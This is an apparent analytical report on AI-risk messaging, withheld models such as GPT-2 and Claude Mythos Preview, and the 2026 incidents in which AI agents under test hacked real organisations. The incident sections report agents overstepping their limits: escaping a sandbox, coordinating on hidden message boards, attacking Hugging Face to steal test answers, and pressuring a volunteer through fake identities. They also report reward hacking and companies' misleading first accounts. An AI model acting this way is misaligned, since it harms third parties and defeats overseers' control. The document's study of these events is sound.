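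Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low score: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. They acknowledge that they have not tested any of these for AI. They plan to campaign on jobs and children first and push for general measures such as safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that the campaign could achieve only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. They do not discuss the risk that voters may trust a group less if they learn it chose the subject of children to build support for rules about extinction.

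### The Engagious focus groups

The following summer, the research firm Engagious tested a single script that moved from present harms to future ones. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which lines they like. The stated purpose was to understand reactions to messages about AI risk. The document does not name a client or give the number of participants.

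The first-round script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face, and the full extent of this incident came out between the rounds. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident.

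The firm recommends this order:

1. Current problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children.
2. The Hugging Face incident, as an example of an emerging problem.
3. Future problems, from people using AI to cause catastrophes to AI becoming a threat on its own.
4. Specific remedies, such as government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch".

The incident may not explain all of the jump between the rounds. Engagious also replaced the line that AI makes people dumber with one about dehumanization, and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. These changes could have contributed, as could differences in who attended.

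A focus group is good for finding out why a line annoys people or what it reminds them of. In the second round, for example, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001* and *Star Trek*. It cannot show what share of voters would react the same way, because there are few participants and they influence one another. Participants also listen to the entire script, which few people do with an advertisement, and the researchers do not find out whether participants still agree a month later. Engagious tested an opposing, optimistic script and reports that it was full of weak arguments, but an opponent might have written a better one.

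In the first round, people supported the six policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, which counts against the need for the third step. A group that wants only those policies could stop after discussing present harms. It would need to talk about catastrophe only if it wanted people to care about that risk for its own sake or to support stronger measures later.

### Free publicity for the industry?

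Some campaigners would drop the executives' warnings for another reason. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, published by the British campaign group Pull the Plug, calls them "criti-hype", meaning criticism that also advertises a technology's power. Jones complains that journalists repeat round numbers, such as a 10 percent chance of extinction, without asking for evidence, which gives AI companies coverage that other firms would pay a lot for. He thinks this leads the public to stop believing any warning, including those he considers serious, such as AI building bioweapons or attacking power grids and other infrastructure.

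The suspicion that the extinction warnings are marketing dates from the day the one-sentence statement came out. The Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), published that day, has the question "is it a marketing ploy" in its web address.

Jones' argument fits executives better than employees. A chief executive who is raising money may benefit if investors think the product is immensely powerful, but Jones' main examples are two Anthropic researchers, one of whom, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned. The blogger thezvi replies in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, which would be odd if the companies wanted the publicity. This is a reasonable defence of the employees, but it doesn't cover executives, who can say what they like.

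The Engagious groups offer a little support for Jones' fear about trust, since the executives' warnings did not convince conservatives. Neither Jones nor Engagious tested whether such warnings make anyone more likely to invest in an AI company.

### Does the Seismic ranking still hold?

Public attention to AI rose sharply in September 2026, around the time of Coxon's resignation. The pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, found that AI's importance to voters grew as much in one week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the voter backlash in the November elections. However, he hosts a podcast that campaigns on AI risk, and his estimate covers every kind of worry about AI.

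People still seem to rank their fears about AI in much the same order. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in October, 65 percent of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Extinction ranked below every other risk the article lists.

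Other polls give much higher figures for extinction because they use questions that are easier to agree with. Shor found that 64 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI *could* threaten humanity's survival. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reported that in a poll for an advocacy group that wants strong regulation, 60 to 65 percent of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed that AI could *eventually* pose such a risk. A person can agree with both statements and still not call the risk high. Even with Shor's wording, more people (80 percent) expected widespread job losses.

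These polls measure what people think will happen, while Seismic asked what would make them act. Someone who considers a risk unlikely might still sign a petition about it because the stakes are so high. Nobody seems to have run the 2025 messages again. Seismic's six themes may also need updating, because they did not include AI hacking secure computer systems, the risk that the most people in the October poll rated as high (73 percent).

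If Trippenbach and colleagues are right that extinction messages fail because people have nothing concrete to compare them with, the Hugging Face incident should have made these messages more effective. The Engagious results fit that prediction. Extinction messages could therefore persuade more people in a new test than they did in 2025 and still rank last.

The ranking may also matter less for legislators than for voters. Trippenbach and colleagues described the message "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as so stark that most people would dismiss it. But it is also the title of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that, according to thezvi, convinced Representative Greg Casar that the risk was real.

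## Withholding a model as a warning: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

An executive can give a speech about extinction without giving up any revenue, which is one reason critics suspect such speeches of being advertisements. A developer can also back its warning by withholding the model. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Giving up sales ought to be more persuasive than a speech, but withholding a model can also be excellent publicity.

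### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. The model could continue any text it was given, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. The company withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, and released a version 8 percent as large. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-2 sometimes made errors, such as describing fires burning under water, and that some other researchers had the skills to build a copy. It said of its decision to withhold the model that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

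Later headlines left out OpenAI's doubts. In August, MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) made the model's most alarming use sound like its main one. In November, The Verge ran *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). OpenAI had not used the words "too dangerous" in February. The phrase is a fair summary of what OpenAI did, but it presents an experiment the company was unsure about as a firm verdict.

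By August OpenAI had released a version half the size of the full model, and MIT Technology Review collected researchers' reactions. Some had dismissed the original decision as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open copy of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model mainly slowed work on defences, because such models were the best tools for detecting the fake text they produced. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a gradual release wouldn't help much because the work was too easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also held back a large model, liked the process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and somebody had to create them.

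When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the half-size version, so releasing the larger model seemed to add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but the company considered that too unreliable to use alone.

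People now cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. The Straits Times' April 2026 opinion column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* says that OpenAI eventually released the model "and nothing happened" except more interest in the company. But OpenAI made its statement about misuse on the day of the full release, so it covers only the nine months when the strongest version was not public. The November findings are consistent with either a small danger or a helpful delay. The case also provides little evidence about whether a warning is believable when it costs the company money, since OpenAI eventually gave GPT-2 away and lost no sales by waiting.

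### What Anthropic announced in April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

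At the launch, Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available, but it hoped to offer equally capable ones widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

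A second post from the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), gives the technical details. It compares the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned the flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

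Carlini and colleagues were more careful than Anthropic's announcement about the claim of "thousands" of high-severity flaws. Human contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. If the other reports held up as well, there would be thousands of such flaws, but the researchers could not "state with certainty" that there were. Anthropic had also sent the most severe-looking reports for review first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest. The announcement stated the estimate as fact, so the company had already dropped the caveat before journalists covered the story.

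Outsiders could not check most of the findings, because more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unfixed and publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims "difficult to verify". To partly address this, they published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the withheld reports. A hash does not reveal a report's contents, but once the report is public, anyone can use the hash to check that it has not been changed. Anthropic promised to publish each report within 135 days of notifying the software's maker.

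### "Too dangerous to release", again

Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* soon repeated the phrase from the GPT-2 story, describing a model that Anthropic "says is too dangerous to release to the general public". As in 2019, the paraphrase is reasonable, though it leaves out the plan to release similar models later.

Outlets differed on whether to present the model's danger as Anthropic's opinion or as fact. Quartz (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit flaws at a level "the company says" surpassed nearly all human experts. Ten days after the announcement, the headline of an Associated Press story by Boak and O'Brien (2026), *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, called it the "dangerous new Mythos model" without attributing that assessment to the company. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos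 access to 70 companies* likewise wrote of "dangerous cyberattack-capable AI". By then a government body had run its own tests, so Anthropic was no longer the only source for the claim.

### Briefings, tests and the company's word

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met with the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources for most of the details, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on Fox News. The Bank of Canada met with Canadian banks that Friday.

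It is less clear what information Bessent and Powell relied on. Anthropic had disclosed that it was discussing the model's abilities with American officials. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a law student's article in Notice & Comment, describes the meeting as a response to a private technical briefing, but does not attribute this to any official. It also criticizes the meeting for producing no written record, which it says leaves the banks unable to verify the grounds for a warning that a court might later hold against them. Hassett said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". This suggests that the government warned the banks before it had finished its own assessment.

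The governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, seems to have learned about the model from the public announcement. On April 14 he recalled learning "last Friday", three days after the launch, that the company "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to a Reuters report in The Star's *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He was still uncertain, and said regulators needed to find out quickly what the model meant. The model dominated that week's spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where officials had expected to talk mostly about war in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Bailey also asked Anthropic to brief the Financial Stability Board, the group of global regulators that he chairs,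 according to Retail Banker International's *Anthropic to share Mythos-linked cyber weakness findings with financial regulator*.

On April 22, an industry group convened by the Bank of England declared British banks "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The next day, Davidson (2026) reported in *BoE Pushes Banks To Combat Anthropic Mythos-Type AI Risk* that the Bank and a trade body had told banks and insurers to strengthen their defences. The two statements are compatible, but people who saw only one headline would get a very different impression from those who saw only the other.

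Wall Street banks had begun testing Mythos by mid-April, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026). British banks could not yet judge the model for themselves. They still had no access on May 29, although Bailey said Anthropic was willing to share it on a trial basis, according to teiss' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*.

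Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests. It had early access to the model and had run similar tests on other models since 2023, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute reported a 73 percent success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It also tested the model on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

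The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that Mythos did about as well as rival models on easier, isolated tasks. The tests also did not cover the claim about thousands of flaws in real software, so they support Anthropic's general warning much better than they support that number, its most quoted.

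In May the institute tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that this version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second simulation, which the first version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10 attempts.

### The bomb shelter

Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the restriction on a podcast as "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to announcing that you have built a bomb and then selling people a bomb shelter for $100 million. He added that some people in the industry used safety as a reason to keep AI in few hands, and that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases. The $100 million figure is a little unfair, because it was the value of the usage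 that Anthropic was giving away. However, companies also commonly offer free usage to win customers who will pay later.

On April 30, about a week after that report, Altman announced that OpenAI's own security tool, GPT-5.5-Cyber, would go only to "critical cyber defenders", who had to apply with their credentials. The headline *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too* pointed out the inconsistency. But OpenAI was limiting only a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, whereas Anthropic had kept an entire model off the general market. A source familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber described it as roughly on par with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

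### When is withholding a product good evidence?

The answer depends on what a company with a harmless model would do. Let *C* be the sales that a company loses by withholding a model and *P* the value of the publicity. If the model really is dangerous, withholding it also spares the company *H*, the cost of the lawsuits, blame and regulation that would follow a disaster. If companies care only about money:

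- a company with a harmless model withholds it if *P* > *C*
- a company with a dangerous model withholds it if *P* + *H* > *C*

So withholding distinguishes a company with a dangerous model from one without only when *C* is larger than *P* but smaller than *P* + *H*. Suppose *C* is $100 million and *H* is $150 million (these numbers are invented). If the publicity, *P*, is worth $40 million, only the company with the dangerous model gains by withholding. If it is worth $120 million, both gain, and the audience learns nothing from the decision.

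Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real values, but *C* may have been smaller than it looks. The company was delaying general sales of this class of model, and it planned to charge more than 50 organisations in the meantime. It may not have had the computing power to serve many more, in which case it lost little by turning other customers away. When Anthropic proposed expanding access to about 120 organisations, the White House objected, partly because officials reportedly feared that the company lacked the computing power to do so without slowing the government's own use, according to an AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026).

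*P* may have been large. The Straits Times noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and powerful products attract investors. The launch partners also included some of the world's richest companies, which could fix their own systems first. Smaller firms had to wait, but many of them use the software the partners were repairing, and open-source maintainers could apply for access.

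Others took the restriction at face value. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised Anthropic for withholding the model, briefing the government and helping companies patch their software, and called this a "public-spirited process". The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks a warning can be both alarmist and an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it. That seems right, so finding a commercial motive does not settle whether the danger is real.

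Letting outsiders test a model is probably better evidence of its abilities than withholding it. If Mythos had been ordinary, dozens of organisations and a government laboratory could have found out within weeks, and Anthropic would have been embarrassed just before selling shares. Partners with free credits might have kept quiet, but the AI Security Institute did not have that incentive. OpenAI could not offer a comparable check on GPT-2 at first, although it later shared the full model with research partners.

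OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is harder to interpret. As a rival, it had a strong incentive to show that Mythos was hype, but it restricted its own tool instead, which suggests that it also saw a danger. It might equally have copied a marketing method that worked. The performance of its models is more informative than its release policy, because it bears out Anthropic's April prediction that hacking abilities like Mythos's would soon spread. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both improved on the AI Security Institute's already steep trend for hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By June, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known software flaws, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026).

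Mythos-class models later broke into real systems during tests, which is further evidence against the idea that the danger was invented. In April, a small group from a private online forum reportedly exposed a weakness in the restriction by gaining access to Mythos without permission, and Anthropic opened an investigation.

It is also uncertain how voluntary the restriction was. Anthropic has consistently described it as its own decision. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) gives the model's ability to assemble complete attacks as a main reason for it. But Hassett's remark makes it sound like an agreement with the government. If officials had asked for the delay, it would be weaker evidence of what Anthropic believed.

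The government openly intervened on June 12, when it barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and another new model, Fable 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The government's letter "did not provide specific details" of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order reportedly came after Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, flagged a way around Mythos 5's safeguards (RANE, 2026). If so, officials were acting on another company's evidence. They never published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The Commerce Department withdrew it on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert).

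According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to around 20 organisations that same month at the government's request, but said it did not want such control to become normal. A limited release on those terms is evidence of what officials feared, but little evidence of what the developer feared.

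## Companies report break-ins by their own AI agents, July to September 2026

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it was warning about attacks that might happen. By July, AI developers were reporting attacks that their own models had carried out during tests, against companies not involved in the testing. The models were running as AI agents, which work through many steps without a person approving each one. A real break-in is harder to dismiss as hype than a prediction. But each developer was the main source of information about its own failure, and at first outsiders knew little beyond what it chose to publish.

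### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an "autonomous AI agent system" had broken into part of its network. The company had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose model was responsible.

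Five days later OpenAI (2026) said the models were its own. It had been running an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied the sandbox with software, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

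OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) traces the incident back to the spring, when agents that were supposed to work separately used OpenAI's internal software store as a message board to share discoveries. The table combines OpenAI's dates with the dates of the intrusion that a Hugging Face co-founder gave Reuters.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the software store |
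| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| July 4–8 | The agents' activity crashes the store. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing, and the agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems prompts it to investigate |
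| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. It was reporting on an outside review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### What OpenAI's first account left out

OpenAI titled its July announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title is true, but it sounds more like a joint project than one company's software hacking the other. The post describes the attack on Hugging Face's servers and then says that OpenAI's security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". Many readers would take this to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack, but the next paragraph explains that Hugging Face had already stopped it when the two teams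 got in touch.

Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not notice the threat until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. The dates OpenAI gave in August are consistent with this. OpenAI's alert came six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and it concerned OpenAI's own network, which the agents were still attacking.

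OpenAI also changed its explanation of what the agents were doing. In July it wrote that "all evidence" suggested they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. By August it had found that most of them already had the correct answer. They had read the public version of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so they went on attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's own grader did not check this, and the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents had also dropped their own tasks to get passwords and access for the group.

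"All evidence" was a strong phrase to use one day after making the connection. The later account is more alarming, which suggests that the July account was mild at least partly because it was written in haste. OpenAI also reported in August that its training may have made the problem worse. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains that agents had sometimes received rewards after exploiting their environment instead of doing the task as intended.

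The number of agents also took weeks to come out. OpenAI's July post named models but didn't give a number of agents. Reuters wrote about "the OpenAI agent", and the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* described "two autonomous OpenAI agents", apparently because OpenAI had mentioned two models. One model can run as hundreds of agents at once. Because the early coverage stayed close to OpenAI's account, it understated one of the more worrying features of the attack.

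OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examine the agents' behaviour. According to Mission Local, they could study behaviour from only 18 days, June 26 to July 13, and agreed not to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response. Fortune (2026) described the period as roughly the week of the breach. By either account, the review did not cover the warning signs in May or the end of the attack on OpenAI's own network.

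Other researchers then studied the German website that OpenAI's agents had broken into in May, an abandoned wiki where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left nearly 20,000 posts. The researchers saw signs that OpenAI had learned of this by June and cut off the agents' access. The company's silence about the wiki is better evidence of how willing it is to disclose than its July announcement. Nobody outside the company seems to have been asking about the wiki, whereas Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the public by the time OpenAI spoke about the July attack, so staying silent then would have been risky.

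### Anthropic finds four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports on a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a fictional network to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the internet connection open.

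In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used passwords from one of them to break into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company, but stopped after finding evidence that the company was real.

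Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have stayed silent for longer. That makes its disclosure better evidence of candour than OpenAI's in July. Some observers still suspected that the announcement was a sales pitch. The analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly paraphrased it as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

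In the announcement, Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI, stressing that OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw to get out, while Claude had used "an open path". It judged its own incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in how people had set up the tests than in the model's conduct.

Over the next six weeks, the company retracted much of this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, blamed a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". On September 9, Anthropic published a full alignment assessment, which called the models' actions misaligned. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed this incident, so Anthropic had widened the search to about 481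 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

The main change in the September assessment concerned what Mythos 5 "believed". In July Anthropic had accepted the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly called the internet a simulation. For the new assessment, researchers restarted the model from various points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the exercise, it took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made "such strong claims" based only on what the model had written.

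Anthropic deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own first account. But anyone who read only the July post, or a story based on it, would still think Claude had made an honest mistake.

### Meta, Google and the British testers

On August 5 Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had hacked another company during a test. Gold wrote in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that the cause was again a misconfiguration by Irregular that had left internet access open. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during tests.

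Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no evidence of lasting harm.

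AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it said the agents had not escaped from a sandbox. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve legitimately. AISI did not treat this as a full excuse, because agents had also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

AISI is a government body with no product to sell, so it had less reason than the companies to protect or advertise the models. But it had its own reputation to protect, because it had designed the test and had no live monitoring. AISI admits both problems in its report.

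### "Escaped" and "rogue"

"Escaped" is a fair word for the OpenAI incident, because the models had to defeat a barrier to get out. OpenAI used longer phrases, such as "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". Its rival Anthropic wrote that the models had "broken out". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* used "escaped" in its headline and explained the sandbox, the flaw and the loosened safeguards.

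The word fits the Anthropic and Meta incidents badly, because somebody had left the door open. Coverage often blurred this difference:

- The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed "similar breakouts".
- Fortune (2026) wrote that Claude had hacked three organisations "after exploiting weaknesses in their testing environments". Claude had exploited weak passwords and similar flaws in the victims' systems, but it had not needed to exploit anything to get online.
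- An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) blamed a "misconfigured AI model". Irregular had misconfigured the test, not the model.

Meta may have encouraged the confusion by saying that Muse Spark had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". CNN then called Meta's testing error similar to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is right for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, whose models had found their own way out.

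Other outlets mentioned the misconfiguration prominently. CTV News put the testing partner's error in its first sentence. CNN opened with "AI agents going rogue" but quoted Meta's explanation soon after. TechSpot also wrote that Claude "went rogue", then mentioned the misunderstanding with the testing partner.

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* also used "rogue" in its headline, which suggests a model that turned against its instructions. But in all these tests, the developers or testers had told the models to hack something, and the models attacked the wrong targets. The article's comparison to a genie that grants carelessly worded wishes is closer to what happened, but it doesn't account for the fact that one of OpenAI's agents noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and others went ahead anyway.

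A later article in Scientific American was more restrained. It explained that OpenAI had loosened the safeguards, and cited an expert who said the agent had combined several flaws but had not invented a wholly new kind of hacking. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* repeated the British institute's request that people interpret its findings "with caution and nuance".

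An escape from a misconfigured test is weak evidence that a model can break out of a secure test, but it can be good evidence of how the model behaves once it is out. The September assessment found Claude's behavior after it got out troubling. A story that omits the open connection exaggerates the models' ability to escape, and a company that talks mainly about the connection plays down how the models behaved.

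### Letters to OpenAI

Politicians responded quickly. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing about models "escaping a testing environment", and the campaign group Public Citizen used the incident to call for a congressional investigation. State attorneys general (2026) sent their own letter on August 4, drawing on Hugging Face's technical report and press accounts. Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic on August 10. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) later said neither reply was adequate and that OpenAI had not released the logs the members had requested.

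On August 26 OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself "and for the world". Nine days later, three state legislators called it "a warning shot to us all", according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The legislators may have taken the phrase from OpenAI, but it is also common in debates about AI.

On September 9, Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman with seven sets of questions about the agents, the outside review and the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to his press release, reporting by the New York Times prompted the letter. Its six footnotes cite METR, the New York Times, the researchers who had found the German wiki, an online discussion forum and two posts on X, but none cites OpenAI's own reports. Blumenthal also quoted an OpenAI employee, as reported by Time magazine, as saying that "related incidents have been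 happening for a while".

Senators Hassan and Ernst had worked directly from Anthropic's report on the Chinese hackers in 2025. OpenAI's July post left out the message board, the wiki and the limits on the review, so Blumenthal knew about them only through intermediaries.

The letter also omits some context. Blumenthal wrote that the agents had looked for security flaws and for chances to cheat on "performance tests", but he did not mention that the test was a hacking exercise with loosened safeguards. He described an operation that "sought" to break into other firms, whereas in OpenAI's account the agents broke in to get the test answers. He also wrote that the reviewers had received data on "a single week", whereas Mission Local's account says 18 days. A reader would get the main facts right but might think the agents had started hacking without any prompting.

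Blumenthal told reporters that the episode "sounds like science fiction, but it's real", according to NHPR's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026). On September 10, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee was investigating OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley's letter to Altman also cited recent public warnings by AI researchers, so the break-in was probably not the only reason for the investigation.

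### The reporting laws

Legislators had already passed laws requiring companies to report serious AI incidents to governments, so that officials would not have to rely on blog posts.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It gives large developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to KQED. The text of the law published by Counsel Stack exempts these reports from public records requests, so the public may never see them.

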